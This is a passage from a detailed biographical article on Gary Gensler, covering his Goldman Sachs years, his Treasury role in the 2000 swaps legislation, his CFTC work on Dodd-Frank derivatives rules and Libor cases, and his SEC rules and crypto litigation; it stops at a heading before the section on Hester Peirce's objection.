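# Gary Gensler: from Goldman Sachs and the CFTC to MIT, the SEC and a warning about AI in finance

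## Goldman Sachs, the Treasury and the choice to leave derivatives unregulated, 1979–2008

Gary Gensler (born 1957) is an American former investment banker who has chaired two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He now teaches finance, public policy and artificial intelligence at the MIT Sloan School of Management.

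| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1979–1997 | Goldman Sachs, finally as partner and co-head of finance |
| 1997–1999 | Assistant Secretary of the Treasury for Financial Markets |
| 1999–2001 | Under Secretary of the Treasury for Domestic Finance |
| 2001–2002 | Senior adviser to Senator Paul Sarbanes |
| 2009–2014 | Chair of the CFTC |
| 2015–2016 | Chief financial officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign |
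| 2017–2019 | Chair of the Maryland Financial Consumer Protection Commission |
| 2018–2021 | MIT |
| 2021–2025 | Chair of the SEC |
| 2025– | MIT |

### Eighteen years at Goldman Sachs

Gensler joined Goldman Sachs in 1979 with two degrees from the Wharton School. He spent the 1980s on mergers and acquisitions, mostly for media companies, and came to lead the firm's media group. His team advised the National Football League on a $3.6 billion sale of television rights, then the most lucrative deal in television history. He made partner at 30, one of the youngest people at the firm to do so.

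He then moved from advising companies to trading, and ran Goldman's bond and currency trading in Asia from Tokyo. In his last job at the firm, as co-head of finance, he was responsible for its accounts and funding worldwide, according to MIT Sloan's *Gary Gensler*. Robert Rubin, a former Goldman colleague who had become Treasury Secretary, brought him into government in 1997, according to BloombergQuint's *Gary Gensler Profile*. Within months the Treasury was in a public fight over derivatives, but Gensler's recent employment at Goldman kept him out of it.

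### What a swap is, and who regulates it

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a commodity price. Some derivatives trade on exchanges. Others are over-the-counter (OTC), meaning two parties negotiate them privately. In a swap, the parties exchange streams of payments.

Suppose a company owes $100 million at a floating interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 5% a year on $100 million and to receive the floating rate, now 4%. The company owes $5 million a year and the bank owes $4 million, so the company pays the bank $1 million. If the floating rate rises to 7%, the bank pays the company $2 million. The two never exchange the $100 million, which is called the notional amount and is used only to calculate their payments. It is far larger than the money at risk. In 1997 Congress's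 audit office put the market value of OTC derivatives at about 3% of their notional amount.

The company could get similar protection by selling futures, which are standard contracts traded on an exchange. Born explained the difference to Congress in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998). On an exchange, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if one of them defaults. In a private swap, each side bears that risk itself but gets terms that fit its own debts and dates.

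The SEC regulates stocks, bonds, funds, brokers and investment advisers, along with options on securities. The CFTC regulates futures and commodity options. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, futures had to trade on an exchange that the CFTC oversaw, unless the law or the agency exempted them. Swaps did not clearly belong to either regulator. When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it broadened the definition of "commodity" enough to include interest rates but did not define a futures contract, so it was unclear whether a swap was a future. If a court decided that it was, and no exemption applied, the contract was illegal and the party losing money on it could refuse to pay.

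The CFTC dealt with this in January 1993 by exempting swaps that met certain conditions. The parties had to be institutions or wealthy individuals, the terms could not be standardized, each side's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal, and the parties could not use a clearing house or an exchange-like trading system. The bans on fraud and manipulation still applied. But the agency had no power to exempt futures on individual companies' securities, so swaps on those securities were lawful only if they did not count as futures.

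### Born's questions and the reply

Brooksley Born, a derivatives lawyer who had chaired the CFTC since 1996, wanted to review the 1993 exemption and told the other regulators so at a meeting in April 1998. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of the meeting. According to the notes, Rubin warned of "uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions", and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, worried that the market would move to London. Nobody knows who took the notes or how closely they follow the speakers' words.

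Born went ahead on 7 May 1998 with a concept release, which an agency uses to seek comment before it proposes any rule. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, the CFTC asked whether the 1993 conditions still suited the market, and whether dealers should face rules on registration, capital, sales practices, record-keeping and reporting. It also asked whether to let clearing houses handle swaps, which would have loosened the existing rules. The agency said it had "no preconceived result" in mind. Rubin, Greenspan and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, responded the same day. In a joint statement published by the Treasury Department (1998), they expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. In June they sent Congress a bill to temporarily stop the agency from making new rules on swaps.

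Born based her case on how much the market had changed in five years. The notional amount of the three types of contract that the swap dealers' trade association counted had grown by 154% between the end of 1994 and the middle of 1997, to $28.7 trillion. Less experienced users had come in, some swaps had become standardized, and the London Clearing House had asked permission to clear them. There had also been large losses. Congress's auditors had listed 360 cases among end-users, 58% of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts. She did not believe the market was "so fragile that mere governmental examination of it will cause dislocation". She warned that "the Commission's hands would be tied" if Congress passed the bill and a crisis followed.

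Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, made the fullest opposing case. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, he said that the release had "cast the shadow of regulatory uncertainty over an otherwise thriving market". Asking how to regulate swaps as futures implied that they might be futures, which put existing contracts in doubt. He added that the parties were mostly large institutions "eminently capable of protecting themselves from fraud and counterparty insolvencies", and that most of them already answered to banking or securities regulators. He also said he had heard from market participants that business was starting to move abroad. He argued that those who wanted more regulation had to prove the need for it.

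The legal argument was strong for swaps on individual companies' securities, because the CFTC could not have rescued those contracts. It was weaker for other contracts, because the agency had stated in the release that every existing exemption remained in effect. There was little evidence of actual harm. Summers offered three examples, all hearsay, including a software company that was "said to have decided" to set up in Britain. Born's staff looked for signs of disruption and found none. In an email from the time, quoted by the Project On Government Oversight, the White House economic adviser Sarah Rosen wrote that by the Treasury's argument "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

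Even if a bank was sophisticated enough to look after itself in a contract, its failure could still harm others. Summers named two grounds for regulating a financial instrument, protecting small investors and preventing manipulation, and mentioned only in passing whether derivatives could worsen a market collapse. Born did not focus on that danger either. Most of her testimony concerned sales practices, outdated exemptions and her agency's independence.

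### Long-Term Capital Management

Gensler took no part in this quarrel. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Gary Gensler* (2010), he explained that he had recused himself because he was in his first year out of Goldman Sachs. In September 1998, when that year was about over, Rubin called him on a Saturday and asked him to go to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund close to collapse. He went with Peter Fisher of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By his account, the fund had about $4 billion of capital, $100 billion of assets (25 times its capital) and derivatives with a notional amount of $1.3 trillion. Gensler cautioned against treating the notional figure as leverage in the same sense, but derivatives on that scale still added risk to a fund with little capital relative to its assets. The Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue with private money.

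The episode was evidence against the claim that sophisticated parties would discipline one another, since the fund's trading partners were some of the largest banks on Wall Street. Congress nonetheless imposed a six-month moratorium on CFTC rules for swaps in October 1998 and asked for further study. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, took on that work.

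In its 1999 report on the hedge fund, the Working Group called for closer regulation of the affiliates in which investment banks kept their swaps business. Greenspan would not agree. Gensler told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had carried wording back and forth between Greenspan and Rubin until they settled on a footnote recording Greenspan's dissent. Officials knew of this gap in oversight nine years before the crisis. The gap also weakened Summers's case, which assumed that regulators already supervised the dealers. Gensler said in 2010 that he had probably shared that assumption.

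### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

Born left office in June 1999. That year Gensler, by then Under Secretary, made the Treasury's case for changing the law in *Testimony Before the House Subcommittee on Risk Management, Research, and Specialty Crops*. He called the market's legal basis "complex and fragile" and asked Congress to make clear that swaps were not futures. He said derivatives let firms pass risk to those better able to bear it and lowered the cost of borrowing. He also said that they allowed "substantial leverage", citing Long-Term Capital Management, and that the Working Group was still studying whether they endangered the financial system.

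Two of Gensler's statements make it harder to see him as simply a deregulator. He said that removing swaps from the Commodity Exchange Act did not necessarily mean leaving them unregulated. He also argued that legal uncertainty created risk because it held back the clearing houses that could contain a default.

The Working Group's second report, in November 1999, settled the policy. Summers, now Treasury Secretary, presented it at a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing (*President's Working Group Report of OTC Derivatives*, 2000). The members, including Born's successor, unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties, and electronic systems for trading them, from the Commodity Exchange Act and permit regulated clearing houses. Greenspan supported the proposals in *Over-the-counter derivatives* (2000). Senator Tom Harkin asked his colleagues to guard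 against "unforeseen risks, especially systemic risks to the broader financial system". In the House, John LaFalce hesitated to enlarge the swaps market before Congress had decided what would happen if a major dealer failed (House Banking Committee, *H.R. 4541—The Commodity Futures Modernization Act*, 2000).

President Clinton signed the Act on 21 December 2000. It excluded most derivatives on financial items, such as interest rates and currencies, from the Commodity Exchange Act when institutions or wealthy individuals traded them with one another off the regulated exchanges. *Analysis of Commodity Exchange Act Legislation* (2001) explains that swaps between such parties were also not to be treated as securities. The SEC therefore could not regulate them as it regulated stocks, though it kept powers against fraud in swaps based on securities. The Act also exempted privately traded energy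 contracts from most CFTC rules, but left farm products under the older rules. A House member had protested in September that the energy provision might pass without debate, according to the Congressional Record (2000).

How much the Act changed is disputed. Gensler (2010), in *Statement of Gary Gensler*, said Congress had acted partly to "confirm the then-existing regulatory practice". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose members included Born, concluded in 2011 that the Act "effectively shielded OTC derivatives from virtually all regulation or oversight". Little changed immediately for banks trading swaps, but the Act limited what regulators could do later. The CFTC had issued the 1993 exemption itself and could add conditions to it, as the Working Group had told Congress in 1994. After 2000, adding such conditions required a new statute.

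Gensler advocated the change, but the record does not show that he designed it. BloombergQuint reports that he "pushed for the passage" of the Act, which is consistent with his 1999 testimony. When the House Banking Committee took up the bill in July 2000, the Treasury's witness was Lee Sachs, who had succeeded Gensler as Assistant Secretary. Gensler told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not attended every meeting on the bill and could not recall anyone mentioning credit default swaps, the contracts that insure against a borrower's default, at the meetings he did attend. He later said that he and his colleagues should have done more.

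Critics often point to the growth of the market after the Act. The notional amount of OTC derivatives rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008, or about 30% a year, up from roughly 13% a year in the two and a half years before the Act. But by the dealers' narrower count, the market had grown by about 45% a year in the mid-1990s, under the old exemption, so the Act cannot explain the whole rise. No major country regulated these markets directly, which lends some support to the fear that business would have moved to London.

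In 2000 Treasury officials told Congress that legal certainty for derivatives would encourage clearing houses and so reduce systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of finance spreads to the rest. Congress permitted clearing but did not require it. Gensler said in 2010 that dealers had found it profitable to keep swaps on their books, and that the risk had stayed there, mostly with five large American institutions.

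### Sarbanes-Oxley and a book on fund fees

In 2001 Gensler became an adviser to Senator Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and helped write the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after ordinary shareholders lost money in accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act tightened regulation by setting up a board to oversee auditors and making chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts.

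In the same year he and Gregory Baer, a former Treasury colleague, published *The Great Mutual Fund Trap*, a book of advice for ordinary investors. They argued that most funds whose managers pick stocks fail to beat the market after fees and trading costs, and that most people would do better in cheap index funds, which hold the whole market. Small yearly charges compound, so $10,000 that would grow to about $100,600 in 30 years at 8% a year grows to only about $66,100 if costs take 1.5 percentage points of that return.

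Gensler advised Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2008 and then Barack Obama's. On 18 December 2008, three months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Obama chose him to lead the CFTC.

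## Chair of the CFTC: bringing derivatives under regulation, 2009–2014

Obama chose Gensler to run the CFTC even though Gensler, as a Treasury official, had asked Congress to limit the agency's powers over swaps. Senator Bernie Sanders blocked the nomination for five months because of Gensler's years at Goldman Sachs and his part in deregulation. Senator Maria Cantwell said that regulators needed "new blood" and that Gensler had once "worked so hard to defang" the CFTC (Congressional Record, 2009).

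### The confirmation

At the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Nomination Hearing to Consider Gary Gensler to be Chairman of the CFTC* (2009), the committee's chairman, Tom Harkin, read out Gensler's 1999 statement that he "positively, unambiguously" agreed with Summers in opposing more regulation of swaps between institutions. Gensler replied that everyone involved, including himself, "should have done more to protect the American public". Senator Kent Conrad, who regretted voting for the 2000 law, told him, "you gave us bum advice".

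Gensler qualified the admission. He mainly regretted not fighting harder for two Treasury recommendations: regulating derivatives dealers, and keeping oil and metals under the same rules as farm products. He said credit default swaps had been "dots on the landscape" in 2000, when interest rate and currency contracts made up about 97% of the market. But he conceded that events had exposed a weakness in the assumption that supervising large institutions would be enough. The 2000 law had made clearing voluntary, but he now wanted Congress to make it compulsory.

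On 14 May 2009 Gensler gave Sanders written commitments to seek capital and margin rules for all derivatives dealers, limits on speculative positions, and registration of hedge fund advisers. The Treasury announced its own plan to regulate swaps the same week. Sanders let the vote go ahead, and on 19 May the Senate confirmed Gensler by 88 votes to 6. Every Republican who voted supported him. Sanders, Cantwell and four other Democrats voted against, though Sanders said this might be Gensler's "Nixon in China" moment.

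### How AIG's swaps became a public debt

Gensler's main example of what had gone wrong was the insurance company AIG. An AIG subsidiary had sold credit default swaps on about $450 billion of debt, collecting regular fees for covering the losses if borrowers defaulted. Some buyers were European banks, which used this protection to reduce the capital their regulators made them hold. No regulator set capital requirements for the subsidiary's swaps.

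A bank might pay AIG $200,000 a year to protect $100 million of mortgage bonds. If the bonds fell in value to $90 million, AIG would face a likely loss of about $10 million, and if AIG had set nothing aside, the bank would be relying on its promise to pay. AIG's contracts generally required collateral only once the protected debt had lost enough value or AIG's credit rating had fallen. In 2008 both happened, and AIG had to find $40 billion of collateral that it did not have. If it had defaulted, its losses would have passed to the banks that had bought protection. Gensler put the taxpayers' contribution to AIG at about $180 billion in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2009).

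Central clearing would treat swaps the way exchanges already treated futures. Each side deposits collateral, called initial margin, with the clearing house at the start and then pays its losses every day. In the example, AIG might deposit $3 million at the start and pay $500,000 on a day when the protection it had sold became $500,000 more costly to honor. AIG could not have let a year's losses build up unpaid, because the clearing house would have closed the contract after a missed payment and used the deposit to cover the loss.

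Congress adopted this approach in Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Obama signed in July 2010. The law gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on single securities or narrow groups of them. Standardized swaps had to go through a clearing house if the regulator required it. They also had to trade on an exchange or a swap execution facility if one made them available, the latter being a platform where several participants can make and accept offers. Dealers had to register, hold capital, and report every swap to a central database. The law called for margin between the parties on swaps that no clearing house would accept.

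The last requirement matters most for AIG, because many of its swaps covered unusual bundles of mortgage debt that a clearing house would probably have refused. Harkin wanted every derivative traded on an exchange, because he thought any exemption for customized contracts would let traders escape the rules by changing a date. Gensler answered that an airline might need to fix the price of a certain grade of jet fuel at a certain airport, and that a ban on customized contracts would push it into some other unregulated contract. He proposed that any swap a clearing house accepted should count as standardized, and that customized swaps should carry higher capital and margin requirements.

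Clearing also concentrates risk in a few clearing houses, whose failure could be disastrous. Gensler pointed out that futures clearing houses had survived the Depression, two world wars and the 2008 crisis. That record is good evidence for clearing simple, heavily traded contracts, but weaker evidence for clearing long-dated swaps, which are harder to value and to sell in a crisis.

### What Gensler asked Congress to add

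The Treasury sent Congress draft legislation in August 2009, and Gensler wrote to the committees within days to ask for a stricter law. *CFTC Chair Gensler Asks Congress for Changes to Administration's Draft Legislation* (Hamilton, 2009) summarizes his requests, some of which Congress granted.

| Subject | Gensler's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange swaps | Remove the exclusion | Congress let the Treasury exempt them, and it did so in 2012 |
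| Companies that are not dealers | Narrow their exemption from clearing | Congress limited it mainly to non-financial firms hedging business risks |
| Customers' collateral | Make dealers keep it apart from their own money | Compulsory for cleared swaps, at the customer's request for others |
| A dealer's bankruptcy | Protect swap customers as futures customers are protected | Congress did so for cleared swaps |
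| Swaps based on both securities and commodities | Give each to one regulator | Congress kept joint regulation |

Gensler feared that dealers would break up currency and interest rate swaps and rebuild them as exempt foreign exchange contracts. The Treasury replied that foreign exchange swaps were mostly short-term and that the parties exchanged the currencies, so they posed a different risk. Manufacturers and airlines objected to mandatory clearing because margin would tie up cash they needed for their businesses. Gensler suggested that banks belonging to the clearing house could lend them the margin. That would have brought more swaps into clearing, but the companies would still have paid for the credit.

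### The record by the end of 2013

In his last speech as chairman, *Remarks of Chairman Gary Gensler at a D.C. Bar Event* (2013), Gensler said the agency had completed 68 rules, orders and guidances. Commissioners had approved two-thirds of its final actions unanimously and nearly 85% with support from both parties. The agency had previously overseen a futures market of $30 trillion to $35 trillion. It now also oversaw swaps, which Gensler put at $400 trillion in *A Transformed Marketplace* (2013) and at $380 trillion later that autumn. These amounts are notional, so they indicate only roughly how much work the agency had taken on. It had about 670 employees, only 36 more than 20 years earlier.

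Clearing houses handled 21% of the interest rate swaps market in 2008 and more than 70% by autumn 2013. The CFTC's rules do not explain the whole rise, because dealers had begun promising the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they would clear more swaps before the law required it. The change lasted, and figures from the Bank for International Settlements have since put the cleared share of interest rate derivatives worldwide at around three-quarters. Clearing houses handle well over half of credit default swaps but very few foreign exchange contracts, which the Treasury had exempted.

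### The Libor cases

The CFTC also used its older powers against banks that had manipulated Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Libor was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates of their borrowing costs, and the organizers discarded the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. According to the CFTC (2012), swaps with a notional amount of about $350 trillion and loans worth $10 trillion were tied to Libor.

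A small change in Libor could earn a trader a lot of money. If Libor was the average of eight banks' estimates and one bank raised its estimate by 0.08 percentage points, Libor would rise by 0.01 points. A trader due to receive three months' interest at Libor on $10 billion would gain $250,000. At Barclays, traders asked the employees who submitted the bank's estimates for higher or lower figures, sometimes daily, and one employee replied, "Done…for you big boy". Traders also sought help from other banks.

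Barclays had a different motive during the financial crisis. Its high estimates had led journalists to ask whether it was in trouble, so senior managers ordered lower ones. The employees who had to submit them objected that the figures were "patently false".

The CFTC began looking into Libor in 2008, before Gensler arrived. It brought its first five cases against firms while he was chairman, and others after he left. The CFTC's *Rabobank to Pay $475 Million Penalty to Settle Manipulation and False Reporting* (2013) lists the agency's penalties in the first five cases, which total $1.765 billion. Other authorities, including Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and its predecessor, fined the same firms separately.

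| Firm | CFTC | US Justice Department | UK regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | $200 million | $160 million | £59.5 million |
| UBS | $700 million | $500 million | £160 million |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $325 million | $150 million | £87.5 million |
| ICAP, a broker | $65 million | None | £14 million |
| Rabobank | $475 million | $325 million | £105 million |

Courts later rejected part of the legal theory behind some prosecutions of individual traders. In 2022 a US appeals court reversed two convictions, holding that an estimate was not false if the bank could legitimately have submitted it, even if a trader's interests influenced it, according to Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR Convictions*. In July 2025 Britain's Supreme Court quashed two more convictions because the trials had been unfair, according to PBS's *UK Supreme Court quashes 2 bank traders' convictions*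 (2025). These rulings left the CFTC's settlements in place. They weaken the case against traders who asked for a figure within a reasonable range, but not the finding that Barclays submitted rates its own staff considered dishonest.

Gensler argued that punishment would not be enough, because banks were lending to one another so rarely that Libor had become "more akin to fiction than fact". He wanted a replacement based on real transactions. Regulators eventually agreed, and the banks' submissions for dollar Libor ended in June 2023.

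### Speed, costs and the 2012 defeat

Critics of Gensler's rule-writing, including Republican commissioners in their dissents, said the CFTC was imposing large costs on companies without properly measuring them. In 2011 the agency's inspector general found that lawyers had dominated the cost-benefit analysis of several proposed rules and that economists had played a lesser part. The agency's staff also had to issue dozens of letters promising not to enforce rules that firms could not yet follow. At his confirmation hearing, Gensler had said the full commission should decide the most important letters of this kind.

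Congress was partly responsible for the hurry because it gave the CFTC 360 days to write most of the rules, a deadline the agency missed. Gensler noted that staff had considered nearly 60,000 public comments and held more than 2,200 meetings. The law required the CFTC to consider costs and benefits but did not require it to quantify them. A federal appeals court accepted that reading in 2013, when it upheld a rule that required more investment funds to register with the agency. The critics therefore had a better argument about the quality of the analysis than about its legality.

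Opponents of the CFTC's rules won in court on position limits, which cap how much of a commodity one trader can hold through derivatives. At his confirmation hearing, Gensler had blamed speculators in part for the 2008 rise in oil prices, though he said he had no figures to show manipulation. The commission voted 3–2 in October 2011 to set limits for 28 commodities, but a federal judge in Washington threw out the rule in September 2012, before it took effect. The CFTC had read the Dodd-Frank Act as requiring limits. The judge found the law ambiguous on whether the agency first had to show that they were necessary, and sent the question back to the agency. The CFTC did not adopt a replacement until 2020, and this time it found that limits were necessary.

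### American rules abroad

Senator Saxby Chambliss warned Gensler in 2009 that traders could easily take their business to London. Gensler agreed that they would look for other places to trade and promised to seek similar rules abroad. Most other countries moved more slowly than the United States, and he decided not to wait for them.

Gensler cited earlier failures to argue for regulating swaps overseas in *Remarks of Chairman Gary Gensler at the CME Global Financial Leadership Conference* (2013). AIG had run its swaps business from London under a French bank license. Lehman Brothers had 3,300 legal entities, and its American parent guaranteed the main foreign one. Long-Term Capital Management operated in Connecticut but booked its derivatives in the Cayman Islands. In each case, losses abroad could come back to the United States.

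In July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance that applied its swap rules to many foreign branches and to foreign affiliates guaranteed by American companies. Firms could follow another country's rules instead where the CFTC judged them comparable. Foreign finance ministers had complained that the United States was regulating their markets. Bank trade groups sued, arguing that by calling a binding rule guidance, the CFTC had avoided the required notice and cost-benefit analysis.

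A federal judge ruled mostly for the CFTC in September 2014, eight months after Gensler left. He held that the Dodd-Frank Act covered foreign activities with a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce, so the agency could enforce its rules abroad without a separate rule on their reach. He treated most of the guidance as a non-binding statement of policy. But he ordered the agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of applying several rules overseas, while leaving those rules in force.

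### Giancarlo's criticism of the trading rules

J. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican who joined the commission in 2014, made the most detailed criticism of Gensler's work in a 2015 paper, *Pro-Reform Reconsideration of the CFTC Swaps Trading Rules*. Giancarlo supported clearing and reporting but objected that the CFTC had copied the futures market, where many people trade identical contracts all day. Swaps are often large, and some trade only a few times a day or less. A dealer that takes on such a swap has to offset the risk, and will quote a worse price if competitors can see the trade coming.

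The Dodd-Frank Act allowed trading on these platforms by "any means of interstate commerce", which Giancarlo took to include telephone brokers. The CFTC instead required firms trading the most standardized swaps to use an open order book or ask at least three participants for a price. Giancarlo argued that European firms were avoiding American counterparties to escape these rules, splitting the market into two smaller ones that would be more fragile in a crisis. He had been an executive at a swaps broker whose business the rules affected, though that does not make his argument wrong.

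Gensler replied that the old system let dealers withhold price information and charge customers more. The law also directed the CFTC to promote price transparency before trades, and the agency had already reduced the number of price requests in its original proposal from five to three. Benos, Payne and Vasios tested the two positions with transaction data in *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2016). They found that trading costs fell after the rules took effect, most for the dollar swaps the rules covered. They also found that dealers had moved much of their trading in euro swaps with one another out of the United States, although this did not seem to make those swaps harder to trade.

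Giancarlo was therefore right that the market would divide by region, but the evidence does not support his fear that customers would get worse prices. The evidence comes from a fairly calm period, so it does not show whether a divided market would hold up in a crisis. Giancarlo became chairman in 2017 and proposed allowing more ways of trading, but the commission later abandoned most of the plan.

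### MF Global

The worst failure during Gensler's tenure came in the futures market, which the CFTC had long regulated. MF Global, a futures broker, went bankrupt on 31 October 2011 after making large bets on European government debt. About $1.6 billion of its customers' money was missing. Two years earlier, Gensler had told Congress that the rule requiring brokers to keep customers' money separate from their own had protected that money from loss since 1974, and he had asked for a similar rule for swaps.

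Jon Corzine, the head of MF Global, was a former leader of Goldman Sachs and an old colleague of Gensler's. Gensler withdrew from the investigation a few days after the bankruptcy, saying he did not want to be a distraction, and Commissioner Jill Sommers took over. Critics said he had left the agency without its chairman in an emergency and should have stepped aside earlier or not at all. They also noted that Corzine had lobbied him that summer against tighter limits on how brokers could invest customers' money. The commission had not yet voted on the limits when the firm failed, and adopted them in December.

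Those limits might not have prevented the loss, because MF Global had used customers' money for its own needs, which existing rules already prohibited. The CFTC had failed to detect this in time. It later tightened its rules on customers' money, and MF Global's customers eventually got all their money back.

### After the CFTC, 2014–2017

Gensler left the CFTC in January 2014 and was chief financial officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 Maryland's legislative leaders chose him to chair the state's Financial Consumer Protection Commission, which examined how changes in federal financial rules might affect residents. The state created an ombudsman for student borrowers in 2018 on the commission's recommendation.

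## Chair of the SEC: market rules, crypto cases and a proposed rule on AI, 2021–2025

Gensler had carried out a new law at the CFTC, but as chair of the SEC from April 2021 he relied mainly on statutes that Congress had passed between 1933 and 1940. He argued that those laws already covered crypto tokens, trading apps and AI, and that investors needed an agency willing to enforce them. Critics in the industry and on the commission said he was making policy through lawsuits and through rules that Congress had not authorized.

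The Senate confirmed him by 53 votes to 45 on 14 April 2021 for a term with two months left, and by 54 to 45 a few days later for a full term ending in 2026. Almost all Republicans opposed him, although every Republican who voted on his 2009 confirmation had supported him.

Gensler presented his long list of new rules as normal for the agency, saying that the SEC had updated its rules in "every generation" since its founding 90 years earlier (Cooley PubCo, 2024).

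### Four market rules

| Rule | Adopted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| One-day settlement of stock trades | February 2023 | In force since 28 May 2024 |
| Central clearing of Treasury securities | December 2023 | In February 2025 the SEC postponed the deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repurchase agreements |
| Private fund advisers | August 2023 | An appeals court struck it down in June 2024 |
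| Climate disclosure | March 2024 | Never took effect; the SEC stopped defending it in March 2025 |

A stock trade settles when the buyer's money and the seller's shares change hands. That used to take two business days, and brokers had to leave collateral with a clearing house in case one of them failed before then. In January 2021, when small investors drove up the price of the video game retailer GameStop, the clearing house asked the trading app Robinhood for about $3 billion overnight, and Robinhood stopped its customers from buying the stock. Under Gensler, the SEC cut the settlement time to one business day, which leaves less money at risk. After the change, the collateral that brokers had to post fell by about $3 billion, or nearly a quarter. Brokers had objected mainly to the start date and wanted three more months.

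With the Treasury rule, Gensler extended central clearing, his remedy for swaps, to the market for US government debt. Hedge funds borrow heavily in that market through repurchase agreements, in which one party sells bonds and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Many of these trades did not go through a clearing house. In March 2020 a rush to sell Treasury securities nearly froze the market, and the Federal Reserve had to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. Gensler's successors delayed the rule but kept it.

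The Fifth Circuit struck down the SEC's rule on private funds. Hedge funds and private equity funds take money from institutions and wealthy people, and the rule would have required their managers to send investors quarterly statements of fees and results, arrange yearly audits and limit special terms for favored clients. Gensler argued that pension funds, and so teachers and firefighters, were paying fees they could not see. The managers answered that such investors could bargain for themselves, the argument Summers had made about swaps in 1998. The court ruled on the SEC's legal authority without settling that question. The SEC had relied partly on a section of the Dodd-Frank Act that lets it restrict conflicts of interest and sales practices, and the three judges held unanimously that the section protected ordinary retail customers and did not cover private funds.

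In 2022, the SEC proposed that public companies report their greenhouse gas emissions and the risks climate change posed to their business. Gensler said investors were already asking for this information and getting it in forms they could not compare. Peirce, a Republican commissioner since 2018, replied that companies already had to disclose any risk that mattered to their finances. After more than 24,000 comment letters, the SEC dropped the most contested requirement, which covered emissions by a company's suppliers and customers. Republican-led states and business groups sued anyway. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 to await the outcome, then stopped defending it before the court decided whether it was lawful.

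Congress explicitly gave the SEC power over clearing and settlement in the 1970s, and the two rules on that subject survived. Gensler's claim to authority was weaker where he had to infer it from broader statutory wording.

### Oranges and tokens

Crypto tokens are digital assets that people hold and transfer on a shared electronic ledger. In 2022 Gensler said that the vast majority of the nearly 10,000 tokens then in existence were securities. If he was right, their issuers had to register the sales with the SEC and publish accounts, or qualify for an exemption, and the platforms that traded them had to register too.

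His argument rested on a 1946 Supreme Court case. The W.J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to visitors from other states, and offered contracts under which a sister company would tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that the buyers had bought an "investment contract", a kind of security, even though on paper they had bought land. Under the resulting Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

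Suppose a start-up sells 10 million tokens at $1 each to pay for building a payments network, and tells buyers that the tokens will gain value as its engineers finish the work. That sale probably meets the test. Bitcoin probably does not, because no company sells or manages it, and Gensler agreed that it was not a security. The answer is less clear when, two years later, a stranger buys one of the start-up's tokens from another holder on an exchange.

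Judges disagreed about whether crypto tokens sold on exchanges were securities. The SEC had sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, in December 2020, before Gensler arrived. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had broken the law by selling about $729 million of XRP directly to institutions, which knew they were funding the company. She held that another $757 million or so in sales through exchanges were not sales of securities, because those buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or another seller. Under her ruling, the law protected professional investors but not ordinary ones. Within three weeks Jed Rakoff, a judge in the same court, rejected her distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had lost about $40 billion in value in 2022. Torres later fined Ripple $125 million, although the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

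The SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023 for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. Coinbase argued that people who bought tokens on its platform had no contract with the issuer, and that a question this important belonged to Congress. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected both arguments in March 2024 and let most of the case go ahead, but dismissed a claim about Coinbase's software for storing tokens.

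Gensler lost in court to Grayscale, an asset manager that wanted to turn its bitcoin trust into an exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade like a stock. The SEC rejected the conversion in 2022 because it considered the bitcoin market open to fraud and manipulation. Since October 2021, however, it had allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, whose price follows bitcoin's almost exactly. In August 2023 three appeals judges in Washington unanimously found the rejection arbitrary, because the SEC had not explained why it treated such similar products differently. On 10 January 2024 Gensler and the two Republican commissioners voted to approve 11 spot bitcoin funds, which hold bitcoin itself, while his two fellow Democrats voted against. He said the court had left him little choice and that the SEC was not endorsing bitcoin.

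### Peirce's objection and Gensler's reply

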